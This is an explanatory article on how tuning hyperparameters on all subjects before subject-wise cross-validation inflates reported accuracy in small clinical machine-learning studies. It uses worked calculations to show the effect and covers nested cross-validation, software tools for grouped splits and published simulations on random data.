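# Hyperparameter tuning on all subjects before subject-wise cross-validation: how it inflates reported accuracy in small clinical machine-learning studies

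## Cross-validation, hyperparameters and the leak between them

Cross-validation estimates how accurately a predictive model will work on cases outside the data that produced it. Researchers train the model on part of the data, test it on the rest, then repeat with different parts held out and average the results. Clinical studies rely on it heavily, for instance when they train a model to detect Parkinson's disease from a voice sample, a brain recording or a wrist sensor. Most such models have settings, called hyperparameters, that someone must choose before training. Many small studies try several settings and keep whichever scores best. If these trials include every patient in the study, and researchers then calculate the reported accuracy on the same patients, that accuracy tends to be too high.

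### Why small studies cross-validate

The simplest fair test splits the patients once, trains the model on most of them, and scores the finished model on the rest. This works well with thousands of patients but not with 30. Setting aside a fifth of 30 patients leaves six for testing, so a single changed prediction moves the accuracy by 17 percentage points. If the model's true accuracy is 70%, the standard error of its score on six patients is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 6), or about 19 points. Even a study of 100 patients that tests on 20 has a standard error of about 10 points, and it can't use those 20 patients for training.

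Wilimitis and Walsh (2023), in *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, favour cross-validation over a single held-out set because health datasets tend to be small, expensive to gather or restricted by privacy rules. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, recommend permanently reserving patients for a test set only when the dataset is large enough or when repeated training would be impractical.

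The usual form is k-fold cross-validation, in which researchers divide the patients into k groups of about equal size, called folds, with k typically 5 or 10. With 30 patients and five folds, they train on 24 patients and test on the other six, then repeat until each fold has been the test fold once. Every patient receives one prediction, from a model trained without that patient, and the researchers report the average score over the folds. Because all 30 patients contribute to the estimate, the standard error in the example falls to roughly 8 points.

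After cross-validation, researchers normally train a final model for clinical use on all 30 patients. The cross-validation score measures how well the same training procedure works with about that many patients, and researchers use it to estimate the final model's accuracy. This estimate tends to be slightly low because each of the five scored models trained on 24 patients rather than 30. Using more folds reduces this bias because each model trains on more patients.

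In leave-one-subject-out cross-validation (LOSO), each test fold is a single person. With 30 patients, the researchers train 30 models, each on 29 people, and test each model on the remaining person. This leaves as much of a small sample as possible for training, but it requires 30 training runs and the scores can be erratic. *Cross-validation*, a chapter of the user guide to the widely used Python library scikit-learn, generally recommends 5 or 10 folds over leaving out one case at a time.

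### Splitting by person

One person usually contributes many records. Ten minutes of EEG (electrical activity recorded from the scalp) cut into two-second windows gives 300 records per person, so 30 people yield 9,000. Record-wise cross-validation shuffles these windows and splits them into folds, so windows from the same person can end up in both the training data and the test data.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, illustrate the problem with splitting data by record using an imaginary study of four people. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to who is ill here, and a model tested on a person it was not trained on would be right about half the time. Suppose each person contributes ten records, and the researchers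 split the data by record. To classify one record from the slow healthy walker, the model can draw on nine others with the same speed and the label "healthy". It scores 100% because it has learned to recognise the four individuals. Little, in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (2017), makes the point more generally, noting that a complex model can learn the link between a person's identity and their diagnosis.

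Subject-wise cross-validation prevents this leak by keeping all of a subject's data on the same side of every split. LOSO always does this because each test fold is one whole subject. For larger folds, scikit-learn has splitting functions that take a subject identifier for each record and keep each subject's records together.

The rule depends on what the model is for. Saeb and colleagues accept a split by time when the model forecasts the future state of someone whose earlier records it already has. They call this prognosis, and they call the classification of new people diagnosis. Wilimitis and Walsh instead suggest record-wise splitting for diagnosis at a given clinical encounter and subject-wise splitting for prognosis over time. It is more useful to ask whether the model will be used on people it has no data on than to rely on these labels. A diagnostic tool for new patients will be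 used this way, and nearly all the studies at issue here concern such tools.

### Settings that training cannot choose

A neural network makes its predictions using thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running a few recordings through the network, comparing the output with the known diagnoses, and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error. A hyperparameter is a setting that someone must choose before training starts.

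The learning rate sets the size of each nudge. The error can swing up and down without settling if the rate is too large, and training takes very long if it is too small. The batch size is the number of recordings the software processes before each nudge. Larger batches give a steadier estimate of the right direction but need more memory. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, so a dropout rate of 0.3 disables about three in ten. *Hyperparameter selection for dataset‐constrained semantic segmentation*, a medical-imaging paper, explains that this keeps the network from depending on very particular combinations of units.

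Training is not used to set these as well because it looks for whatever lowers the error on the training patients. Dropout raises that error on purpose, so training would push the dropout rate to zero. *What Is Hyperparameter Optimization?*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives this example and adds that the resulting network might do worse on new data. The learning rate and batch size raise a further difficulty because they control how training adjusts the network. To work out which way to change a learning rate, the software would have to trace its effect back through the entire training run, and there is no simple way to do that.

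Researchers choose hyperparameters by trial, a process called tuning. They list candidate values, train a network with each configuration (one complete combination of values), score each network on patients not used to train it, and keep the best configuration. Three learning rates, three dropout rates and three batch sizes make 27 configurations.

A validation set is the group of patients used to choose the hyperparameters. A test set is a group used only for the final score, after all the choices have been made. The two groups must contain different people because, according to the scikit-learn guide, a researcher can keep adjusting settings until the model does as well as possible on whichever patients supply the score. Many papers call any held-out fold a validation set, so a reader has to check how the researchers used it. A study of 30 patients has few to spare for a separate validation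 set, and the obvious way to avoid setting any aside is to tune by cross-validation on everyone.

### Tuning leakage

Tuning leakage means choosing hyperparameters with data from subjects later used to test the model. Splitting by subject does not prevent it, because the leak happens before the split.

Suppose researchers tune the dropout rate on all 30 patients. A network with a rate of 0.2 misclassifies patient 7, while a network with a rate of 0.5 classifies the patient correctly. That success raises the average for 0.5, which turns out to be the best rate overall. The researchers then run LOSO with 0.5 throughout. To test on patient 7, they remove all of that patient's recordings and train on the other 29 patients. Patient 7's recordings don't affect this network's weights, but they already helped determine its dropout rate. The same is true of each of the other 29 patients.

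The value 0.5 may have won partly because it suits this kind of data, an advantage that would carry over to new patients. It also won partly by luck with these 30 people, and that luck inflates the reported score because the score comes from the same 30 people. Sauer and colleagues describe the resulting optimistic bias as anywhere from slight to substantial. PNI Lab's *The Second Villain*, a lecture page on leakage, says the bias should be largest with many hyperparameters, few subjects and leave-one-out testing, and may be negligible with a large sample and a narrow range of values.

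Drawing new folds after tuning does not remove the leak if the scored patients took any part in the tuning. Sauer and colleagues count this as leakage even when the two steps used different splitting schemes, such as a single split for tuning and k-fold for scoring.

The error is easy to miss on the page. Here is an invented methods paragraph of a familiar kind:

> We recorded resting EEG from 30 participants (15 patients, 15 controls) and cut each recording into two-second windows. We chose the learning rate, dropout rate and batch size by grid search, keeping whichever of 27 combinations had the highest cross-validated accuracy. We then evaluated the network with these settings using leave-one-subject-out cross-validation, so no window from the test participant entered the training set.

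A grid search tries every listed combination of settings. The last sentence of the paragraph is true, and it rules out record-wise leakage. But the sentence before it shows a different leak. The search ran once on all 30 participants, so every test participant had already helped to pick the settings. Nested cross-validation fixes this by repeating the search within each fold, using only the 29 training participants.

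*Neural Efficiency and Attentional Instability in Gaming Disorder*, an EEG study that also had 30 participants and used LOSO, states explicitly that hyperparameters were tuned "exclusively within the training data of each fold". In *Recognition of eating episodes via commercial smartwatch sensors analysis*, Vedovelli, Bhuyan and colleagues (2026) disclose that they selected hyperparameters on the same LOSO folds they used for reporting. They then reran the analysis with nested tuning, which made almost no difference for their tuned tree-based models. This kind of leakage is a flaw in the test design regardless of how much it distorts a given result.

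Many papers report less than either of these. A researcher who tries a few settings by hand may not think of it as tuning, and so may not report it. Sauer and colleagues would also count choices in data preparation as hyperparameters, such as how to fill in missing values or trim outliers. On that view, a team that tries three ways of handling missing values on all patients and keeps the most accurate one has tuned a hyperparameter.

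*Data leakage detection in machine learning code* classifies the repeated use of test data to choose settings as "multi-test leakage". The related terms "overtuning" and "overhyping" refer to fitting the settings to chance features of the patients used for tuning. This can also happen in a nested design, but there it shows up in the results on the outer test patients.

### Two neighbouring errors, and what does not leak

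Record-wise splitting, which puts the same person's recordings in both training and test data, is a different error from tuning leakage. In *Impact of the Choice of Cross-Validation Techniques*, by Tougui, Jilbab and El Mhamdi, it raised one classifier's cross-validated accuracy on Parkinson's voice recordings by about 11 points. Selecting features on the whole sample is a third error, in which researchers use the test patients' diagnoses to decide which measurements the model receives before cross-validation starts. A study can make any one of these errors without the others, and subject-wise splitting prevents only the record-wise one. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic*, a review of models built on medical images, lists feature selection and hyperparameter selection as separate stages at which leakage can arise.

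Hyperparameters cause no leakage when researchers fix them in advance, whether by keeping the software's defaults, taking values from earlier publications, or deciding on practical grounds. Sauer and colleagues describe a palliative care project whose team limited a decision tree to four levels so that clinicians could use it. Because the data played no part in that decision, ordinary subject-wise cross-validation gives a fair score.

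Hyperparameters chosen on people who are not scored do not leak either. *ECG-Based Emotion Recognition Using Beat-Level Complementary Feature Fusion*, a study that infers emotional states from heart signals, reserved three participants for choosing hyperparameters and ran leave-one-subject-out cross-validation (LOSO) on twelve others. Each fold trained on eleven of the twelve, validated on the same three and tested on the one left out. The reported accuracy did not include the three validation participants. If it had, the leak would have returned for them.

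Borrowed or default settings may produce a weaker model than tuned ones because good values seldom carry over directly from one dataset to another, according to Dive into Deep Learning. But the score is not inflated by tuning as long as the settings stay fixed. A researcher who runs LOSO with the default dropout rate, dislikes the accuracy, changes the rate and runs LOSO again has tuned on all subjects, even if the paper mentions only the second run.

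## A worked example: 27 configurations tried on 30 patients

An invented study shows how much tuning on all subjects can add to a reported accuracy. It has the same design as the invented EEG study quoted above, with 15 ill and 15 healthy people, all called patients here. The network classifies every two-second window, then gives each patient the diagnosis it gave to most of their windows. The 27 configurations combine three learning rates (0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01), three dropout rates (0.2, 0.35 and 0.5) and three batch sizes (16, 32 and 64).

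In this invented study, the recordings contain no information about the disease. The two classes are equally common, so each of the 27 configurations would be right half the time on new patients. Any excess over 50% in the reported accuracy is therefore optimism, meaning the reported accuracy minus the model's accuracy on new patients.

### The best of 27 scores

One LOSO run produces one prediction for each of the 30 patients. Each prediction has a 50% chance of being right, so the number of correct predictions behaves like the number of heads in 30 coin tosses. The standard deviation of the accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091, or 9.1 percentage points, so a single run could easily give 43% or 57%.

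The researchers run LOSO 27 times, once per configuration, and keep the best score. Suppose for now that the 27 scores are independent. The largest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is 50 + 2.0 × 9.1, or about 68%. An exact calculation with coin tosses instead of the normal curve gives 20.4 of 30 patients classified correctly, also 68%.

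A researcher who tried only one configuration would classify 20 or more patients correctly by chance about one time in 20. With 27 independent tries, the best configuration gets 20 or more right about three times in four, and it reaches 70% or better 44% of the time. A standard significance test on the best score doesn't account for the other 26 tries, so 20 out of 30 would look like a result that chance rarely produces.

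This is the overtuning mentioned earlier. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) calls it over-fitting in model selection.

The coin-toss model slightly oversimplifies LOSO. The 30 training sets are nearly identical, so a lean towards one diagnosis can affect many predictions at once and widen the spread of scores. Removing one patient also leaves 14 people of that patient's class against 15 of the other, so a model that has learned nothing and predicts the more common class gets every test patient wrong. Scores on noise can therefore average below 50% and have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, which makes 68% an approximation.

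### A formula for other studies

The same reasoning gives an approximate formula for the expected best score:

expected best score ≈ p + √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − r) × E[max of k]

- p is the true accuracy of each configuration on new patients, 0.5 in the example. The formula assumes that all the configurations are equally good.
- n is the number of patients, here 30.
- k is the number of configurations, here 27.
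- r is the correlation between the scores of any two configurations. It is 0 if their luck is unrelated and 1 if they always get the same patients right.
- E[max of k] is the average value of the largest of k random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0 for one draw, 0.85 for three, 1.49 for nine, 2.00 for 27 and 2.43 for 81.

The first square root is the standard deviation of one score. It uses the number of patients because windows from the same person tend to be right or wrong together. Using 9,000 windows instead of 30 patients would shrink the standard deviation to half a point, which is far too small for a study of 30 people.

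The second square root corrects for configurations that resemble each other. Two networks that differ only in batch size will usually give most patients the same diagnosis. When the true accuracy is 50%, r equals 2a − 1, where a is the share of patients on whom the two configurations agree. If they agree on 85% of the 30 patients, about 25 or 26 people, r is 0.7.

Correlation between the scores reduces the expected gain because part of the luck in each score is common to all 27 configurations. For instance, the sample may happen to include people whom any network would classify correctly. This shared luck raises or lowers all the scores together, so picking the best one gains nothing from it, and it averages to zero over many studies. The gain comes only from the luck that differs between configurations, which makes up a share 1 − r of the variance. With r = 0.7, the expected gain falls from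 18 points to 18 × √0.3, or about 10 points, and the reported accuracy is about 60%.

Having more patients also reduces the optimism, but slowly, because the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients. Ten times as many patients would cut the optimism by a factor of about three.

| Patients | Standard deviation of one score | Expected best of 27, r = 0 | Expected best of 27, r = 0.7 |
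|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points | 68% | 60% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 60% | 55% |
| 300 | 2.9 points | 56% | 53% |

Every accuracy in the table should be 50%. Most of the inflation comes from the first few configurations, and trying just three already adds nearly 8 points. A fourth hyperparameter with three values would triple the grid to 81 configurations but raise the expected best score for 30 patients only from 68% to 72%, even if the scores were independent.

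Selecting the best score also inflates accuracy when the data contain real signal. If all 27 configurations had a true accuracy of 70%, the formula would give an expected best score of about 87% for independent configurations, making a moderate classifier look strong. The exact figure is 86%, because the normal curve fits less well as scores approach 100%. When the configurations differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real and carries over to new patients, so the optimism is smaller than the formula gives.

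The effect can be tiny on easy problems. *Nested versus non-nested cross-validation*, an example in the scikit-learn documentation, tunes a classifier with six configurations on the iris dataset of 150 flowers. Over 30 repetitions, the winning score averaged 0.76 percentage points higher than the nested one. The formula gives a gain of 1.0 point for 150 cases and six configurations, assuming a true accuracy of 97% and r = 0.7. It can't replace measuring the effect with real classifiers, as several teams have done on random data.

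### Reporting the winner's own score

The most direct way to end up publishing 68% is to run LOSO for each of the 27 configurations and report the highest score in the abstract. This is flat cross-validation, in which the same cross-validation is used both to choose the configuration and to estimate its accuracy.

Common software makes this easy to do by accident. scikit-learn's usual tool for a grid search is GridSearchCV. According to its *GridSearchCV* reference page, the `best_score_` attribute holds the mean cross-validated score of the winning configuration. That score is useful for ranking configurations, but as an estimate of accuracy on new patients it has the optimistic bias calculated above, because the search selected it for being the highest.

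### Freezing the settings and running LOSO again

A team might try to avoid this by splitting the work into two steps. They first tune on all 30 patients with five-fold cross-validation, which takes 27 × 5 = 135 training runs, and choose a learning rate of 0.001, a dropout rate of 0.5 and a batch size of 16. They then freeze these values, run LOSO once, and report the resulting accuracy. The second step takes only 30 more training runs, and nobody picks a maximum in it.

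This leaks as well, because the LOSO run tests the same 30 people whose diagnoses decided the settings. Suppose that, by chance, the healthy people in the sample tensed their jaw muscles a little more during recording, and that only one configuration, with a dropout rate of 0.5, picks up this difference. That configuration scores highest in the tuning run. The new LOSO run uses the same recordings, so jaw tension still separates the two groups. Patient 7 is absent from the training data in the seventh fold, but the other 29 show the same accidental pattern, so the network tends to classify patient 7 correctly. New patients would not show the pattern, and the network would do no better than chance on them.

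The optimism that remains after the configuration is frozen depends on s, the correlation between a configuration's luck in the tuning run and its luck in the later LOSO run. If the configurations are independent, the expected LOSO accuracy is 50 + 18s percent. That is 68% at s = 1, the same as if the team had published the winning score directly. It is 59% at s = 0.5 and falls to 50% only at s = 0.

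In practice s should be well above zero, because both runs use the same patients, recordings and settings. Only the division of patients into folds, the network's random starting weights and the order of the training data change, so rerunning with frozen settings removes only the luck that came from those three sources. If the tuning run also used LOSO and the software contains no randomness, the second LOSO run reproduces the winning score exactly.

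The same flaw arises when researchers choose a model's input measurements before they cross-validate. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, a section of an online textbook, explains that resampling cannot measure the impact of a selection step done outside it. In the frozen-settings study, LOSO repeats the training 30 times but never the search. Its score therefore reflects how training varies from one set of patients to another, but not how much the choice of settings varies.

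### Nested cross-validation, step by step

Nested cross-validation moves the search inside the LOSO loop. An outer loop holds out one patient at a time. For each held-out patient, an inner cross-validation on the other 29 chooses the configuration, and the held-out patient only supplies the final score for that fold. For the invented study, the procedure is:

```
correct = 0
for each patient P of the 30:                       # outer loop
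    others = the 29 patients without P
    divide others into 5 groups of whole patients   # inner folds
    for each configuration C of the 27:
        for each group G of the 5:
            train a network with settings C on others without G
            score it on the patients in G
        inner_score[C] = average of the 5 scores
    best = the configuration with the highest inner_score
    train a new network with settings best on all 29 others
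    if this network diagnoses P correctly: add 1 to correct
report correct / 30
```

When P is patient 7, the researchers set aside all of patient 7's windows. They divide the other 29 people into four groups of six and one of five, and train every configuration five times, each time on 23 or 24 people. If a dropout rate of 0.2 gives the best average, they train a new network with that setting on all 29 people, use the network once to diagnose patient 7, and record whether the diagnosis was right. Then they return patient 7 to the pool, take out patient 8, and repeat the whole search.

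In nested cross-validation, patient 7's diagnosis plays no part in choosing the settings for the network that diagnoses patient 7. Because that diagnosis is random in the invented study and unrelated to everything in the search, the average nested score returns to roughly 50%. The winning inner scores are still too high, at about 68% for independent configurations, but the researchers use them only to rank the settings.

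Nesting removes the optimistic bias but not the ordinary noise of a small sample. With 30 patients, the nested score still has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. By the coin-toss calculation, 18% of nested studies on pure noise would report an accuracy of 60% or more, and about 5% would report 67% or more. These errors average out over many studies, whereas flat cross-validation nearly always overestimates accuracy.

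Every other step that learns from the data must also happen inside the loops. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide to validation in biomedical research, gives a template methods paragraph for almost the same design, LOSO over 30 participants with five inner folds that keep each participant's data together. In the template, the researchers fit the scaling and feature selection on each inner training fold, then apply them unchanged to the matching validation fold. Choosing when to stop training a network must also happen inside the loops if the choice is based on held-out patients.

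Nested designs also work on larger datasets. *EMFE* (2026), a study of malaria detection in blood-cell images, divided 27,558 images from 200 patients into 20 outer folds, with three inner folds within each outer training set. Each patient's images stayed together in both loops. The paper's methods section contrasts this design with a single search over the whole dataset before the outer evaluation, which would have let every test fold influence the settings.

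### What nesting costs

*RobustModelMaker* (2026), which presents software for nested cross-validation, calculates the number of training runs in the inner searches as outer folds × inner folds × configurations, which here is 30 × 5 × 27 = 4,050. Training one final network per outer fold brings the total to 4,080 fits. Flat cross-validation with LOSO needs 27 × 30 = 810 fits, and tuning with five folds before a LOSO run with frozen hyperparameters needs 165.

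If one network takes ten minutes to train, 810 fits take nearly six days on one machine and 4,080 take about four weeks. The outer folds are independent, so a team with 30 processors can run one fold on each and finish in under a day. Simpler models, such as logistic regression, are also quicker to fit. Wilimitis and Walsh used logistic regression to predict deaths among 41,121 hospital visits and called the differences in training time inconsequential, even though the time for nested cross-validation grew with the square of the number of folds.

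Most of the computation in the invented study comes from having 30 outer folds. With five outer folds of six patients, nesting takes 5 × 5 × 27 + 5 = 680 fits, fewer than flat cross-validation with LOSO. However, each scored network then trains on 24 people instead of 29. This may be reasonable for a small study, since slightly underestimating accuracy is less of a problem than overestimating it by 10 or 18 points. A team can also search fewer configurations. Drawing ten at random from the grid would reduce nested LOSO to 1,530 fits.

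The template in *Model validation in machine learning* includes a useful negative control, though it takes a lot of computation at any of these sizes. It shuffles the diagnoses between people 999 times and repeats the complete pipeline, including tuning, each time. The average score shows how well the pipeline appears to perform when the diagnoses carry no signal. If the pipeline leaks, that average is well above chance. For the nested study with LOSO, the control would need about four million more fits. That is realistic for a model that trains in milliseconds, but at ten minutes a fit it would take 77 years on one machine.

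### Thirty searches with different winners

In the invented study, nested cross-validation runs 30 searches, one without each patient, and they may not all select the same configuration. The search without patient 7 might select a dropout rate of 0.2 and the search without patient 8 a rate of 0.5. Any two outer training sets share 28 of their 29 patients, so when two searches select different configurations, swapping one patient was enough to change which configuration ranked first.

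In *bioLeak*, a paper on an R package for detecting and preventing leakage, Korkmaz (2026) simulates data from 40 subjects with three measurements each, using predictors that are noise. With three outer folds, the nested search chose penalty strengths of 0.928, 0.838 and 0.003 for the model. Korkmaz notes that such jumps in the chosen penalty are typical when there is no real signal. The average outer accuracy was 42%, no better than chance.

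If all 30 searches choose the same learning rate, the data probably favour it. If the choices scatter across the grid, either the configurations perform about equally well or the study is too small to tell them apart. The guide to nestedcv, another R package, warns that tuning on small datasets may pick settings partly at random, which may make performance noisier than it would be with fixed settings. It recommends plotting the tuning results to see whether a setting has any systematic effect.

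The guide also suggests choosing settings by log loss instead of accuracy when the dataset is small. Log loss scores predicted probabilities and penalises confident wrong predictions most. With 29 people, one changed prediction moves accuracy by more than 3 percentage points, while log loss changes gradually as the probabilities change. Korkmaz's example uses a different safeguard, the one-standard-error rule, which selects a simpler model whose inner score is within one standard error of the highest.

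The final nested score comes from 30 networks with up to 30 different sets of settings, so it can't describe one particular network. The researchers discard all 30. Wainer and Cawley (2021), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, explain that the score estimates the performance of the full method that generates the final model, including hyperparameter tuning. (They think flat cross-validation is often good enough for choosing between algorithms.) In the invented study, the score estimates how often a network will diagnose a new patient correctly if a team takes 29 patients, searches these 27 configurations with five-fold cross-validation and trains the network with the winner.

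### Building the model that goes into use

A clinic needs one network with one set of settings. Wainer and Cawley say the usual way to get it is to run the search once more on all the data. In the hypothetical study, the researchers would run five-fold cross-validation for all 27 configurations on all 30 patients, which takes 135 fits, and then train a final network on all of them with the winning settings.

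This final search uses every patient, as the leaky designs do, but it doesn't inflate the reported accuracy because the researchers don't report its winning score. For the final network, they report the nested accuracy, which they get by repeating the same procedure 30 times, each time on 29 patients. If the final search has a winning accuracy of 68% and the nested accuracy is 50%, they should report 50%.

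The nestedcv package follows this recipe, running a last round of cross-validation on the whole dataset to set the final hyperparameters. In Korkmaz's example, bioLeak instead takes the median of each numerical setting selected in the outer folds and the most frequent value of each categorical one, then fits the final model to all the data. This saves a search, but with several hyperparameters the medians can form a combination that was not selected in any fold. The nested score also then comes from a slightly different procedure than the one that built the final model. Repeating the search on all patients avoids both problems.

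### How nesting goes wrong

Researchers can call a design nested and still implement it incorrectly. Only some of these mistakes inflate the reported accuracy.

The researchers hold out whole patients in the outer loop but split the inner folds by record, so the same patient can appear in both the training and validation data. The inner search then favours configurations that are good at recognising individuals, such as a low dropout rate that lets the network memorise each person's EEG. The reported score is still fair, because the held-out patient played no part in the search. But the settings were chosen for recognising familiar patients, so the network will probably do worse on new people than it could have, which tends to lower the reported accuracy. The error inflates accuracy only if the researchers publish the inner scores.

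The mismatch is easy to miss in a methods section. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of the internal workings of language models, kept groups together in its five outer folds, but split its three inner folds to balance the classes without regard to groups.

Thirty different winners are awkward to report, so a team may want to choose a single configuration. They pick the one with the best average inner score across all 30 searches, or the one that won most often, and then rerun the outer loop with that configuration for every patient. Patient 7 was in the inner data for 29 of the 30 searches, so patient 7's diagnosis helped choose the configuration that is now tested on patient 7. This brings back the leak of the frozen-settings design and takes 25 times as much computation.

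*Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction* (2026), a software-engineering study, contains a milder version of this problem. The researchers used ten outer and five inner folds, collected the best settings from all ten outer training sets, and evaluated all of these settings on every test fold, so some settings were scored on data that had helped select them. They chose this design to reduce the bias of relying on a single best configuration, and using several configurations probably does soften the effect of this overlap.

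Combining the settings across folds is harmless if researchers use the combined settings only to build the final model, as bioLeak does, but it causes a leak if they also score those settings on the same patients.

**Rerunning the outer loop and reporting the best score.** A nested score is a fair estimate only if the researchers would have reported it whatever its value. Suppose they run the nested procedure, get 47%, switch to a different type of network, run it again, and continue until they have five results. Each result is a fair estimate on its own, but choosing the best of the five is a new search over all 30 patients, so the formula applies with k = 5. E[max of 5] is 1.16, so the expected best score on noise is about 61% if the five results are independent and 56% if the correlation between them is r = 0.7.

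Comparing several algorithms by their outer scores and reporting the best score also inflates the reported accuracy. Choosing the algorithm in the inner loop, along with its settings, avoids this. Wilimitis and Walsh recommend making the choice there in their list of steps for cross-validation.

Even when the analysis stays the same, researchers can repeat it with new random folds and report the best result. In the nestedcv guide, eight repeats of nested cross-validation on a standard dataset of sonar readings gave accuracies from 73.1% to 78.9%, with a mean of 75.7%. Reporting the best run would raise the reported accuracy 3.2 points above the mean without any change to the model. The mean is a steadier estimate than any single run.

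### Subject groups in current software

Many researchers create the inner folds with a software library, and it is easy to overlook the settings that determine whether each subject stays in one fold. In scikit-learn, GridSearchCV makes an ordinary or class-balanced split by row if the researcher gives it a plain number of folds or leaves the option empty. If each row is an EEG window, this is record-wise cross-validation. To keep all of a patient's windows in the same fold, the researcher has to choose a grouped splitter, such as GroupKFold.

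For years, it was hard to split by patient in the inner search of a nested design. The usual way to nest in scikit-learn is to place a GridSearchCV inside another cross-validation function, which treats the entire search as a model. The outer function could use the patient identifiers for its own splits but had no general way to pass them to the tools inside it. Stefanie Senger's post on the scikit-learn blog, based on a talk at EuroSciPy 2026, describes a nested search with a grouped splitter as one of the combinations that used to fail. A researcher who met the error could avoid it by setting `cv=5` for the inner search, which runs without complaint but ignores which patient each record came from.

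The newer mechanism is metadata routing, where metadata means any information about the rows apart from the measurements and the diagnoses. scikit-learn's *Metadata Routing* guide covers how to switch it on and includes an example with grouped splits in both loops. For the invented study, the code would look roughly like this:

```python
import sklearn
from sklearn.model_selection import (
    GridSearchCV, GroupKFold, LeaveOneGroupOut, cross_validate)

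sklearn.set_config(enable_metadata_routing=True)

search = GridSearchCV(model, grid, cv=GroupKFold(n_splits=5))
result = cross_validate(search, X, y, cv=LeaveOneGroupOut(),
                        params={"groups": patient_id})
```

The outer loop leaves out one patient at a time, and the inner search divides the other 29 into five groups. GridSearchCV refits the winning configuration on all 29 by default, so the code needs no separate refitting step. The scores are per-window accuracies for each patient, which the researchers would still have to turn into one diagnosis per person.

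Routing is off by default, and according to the guide it is experimental and may change without the usual notice period. A researcher who prefers not to depend on it can write the outer loop by hand and, in each pass, give the inner search the identifiers of the 29 training patients. BioPsyKit, a Python package for psychological and physiological data, has a function for nested searches that takes an outer splitter, an inner splitter and the subject groups as separate inputs.

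To set up nested, subject-wise cross-validation in the R package bioLeak, the researcher names the column that identifies the subjects, selects the subject-grouped mode and requests a nested plan. The package attaches inner folds to each outer fold, and a tuning function runs the search within them. The function supports classification and predicting numerical values, but not yet survival analysis, which models the time until an event such as death.

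The nestedcv package requires more care when each patient contributes several rows. By default, it makes ten outer and ten inner folds and balances them by diagnosis, without keeping each patient's rows together. For grouped data, its guide refers to a function in the R package caret that keeps groups together, and the researcher has to pass the resulting fold lists to both the outer and inner loops. The leave-one-out option for the outer loop also splits by row, so it is equivalent to LOSO only if each patient has a single row, for instance after averaging over the windows.

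These tools all depend on the researcher supplying the right identifier. bioLeak can check a finished analysis for several signs of leakage, but Korkmaz cautions that no such audit can reconstruct a grouping variable the researcher left out.

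## Tuned classifiers on random data, and the autism studies

The best-of-27 calculation treats all configurations as equally good and their errors as coin tosses. Real classifiers don't fit these assumptions exactly, so several teams have tuned them on random data, where they know the correct accuracy in advance. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, ran an early experiment of this kind, which later papers build on. They had cancer genetics in mind, where a study might measure the activity of thousands of genes in a few dozen tissue samples.

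### 6,000 random genes and 40 samples

Varma and Simon generated at least 1,000 datasets per simulation. Each dataset had 40 samples, 20 from each class, and 6,000 simulated genes with the same distribution in both classes, so no classifier could do better than chance.

They tuned two classifiers. The shrunken centroids method averages the gene profiles of each class into a centroid and assigns a new sample to the nearer one. Its hyperparameter controls how far both centroids shrink towards the overall average, which removes genes that barely differ between the classes. A support vector machine (SVM) draws the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes. They tuned two of its hyperparameters, the penalty for misclassified training samples and how sharply the boundary could bend.

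For each dataset, Varma and Simon kept the setting with the lowest cross-validated error, using ten folds for the centroids and leave-one-out for the SVM. They then trained a final classifier with that setting on all 40 samples and tested it on 20,000 new ones.

Both final classifiers misclassified 50.0% of the new samples. The lowest cross-validated errors averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for the SVM, so a researcher using flat cross-validation would have reported accuracies of about 62% and 58%. These accuracies were 12.2 and 8.3 percentage points too high. With 40 cases, picking the best of about ten independent classifiers gives an average gain of 12.2 points, and picking the best of about four gives 8.3. The SVM search covered a millionfold range of the penalty, so it must have included many more than four settings, but neighbouring settings tend to misclassify the same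 samples.

The SVM figure reflects leakage from tuning alone, because Varma and Simon chose the three most promising genes in every fold using only the 39 training samples. They searched fewer options than the published method they were imitating, which may have reduced the bias.

Results varied widely between datasets. The tuned centroid classifier had an estimated error below 30% on 18.5% of them, so nearly one study in five would have reported more than 70% accuracy on random data. For the SVM, Varma and Simon give this share as 38% in the abstract but 22.2% in the results table. The table's figure is more believable, because the table also lists the SVM's estimated error as more than 20 points too low on 25.3% of the datasets. Since the true error was always close to 50%, these are nearly the same datasets as those with an estimated error below 30%.

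### Why nested scores fell below chance

Varma and Simon also tested nested cross-validation, with leave-one-out as the outer loop. On random data, the nested error of the shrunken centroids classifier averaged 54.2%, against a true error of 50.0%. They tested the SVM on data with a real signal, in which ten of the 6,000 genes differed between the classes by one standard deviation. Its nested error was 35.3%, against a true error of 32.0%. They called the procedure almost unbiased and attributed the remaining overestimate to training on 39 samples instead of 40.

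This can't explain the result on random data. When there is nothing to learn, a classifier trained on 39 samples is wrong half the time, and more samples wouldn't help. It is also a poor explanation of the SVM result. If each sample removed from training lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, the SVM would be guessing at random with 34 training samples.

A better explanation is the class imbalance already seen in the invented study. Leaving out one sample puts its class in the minority, 19 against 20, so a classifier that finds no useful signal tends to predict the larger class and get the left-out sample wrong.

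Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, found that the effect severely biased accuracy only in small, balanced datasets with little signal, which describes many clinical studies with matched controls. They found no such bias in a classifier that picks the class with the nearer average and ignores class sizes. Shrunken centroids is closely related to that classifier, so it might seem exempt.

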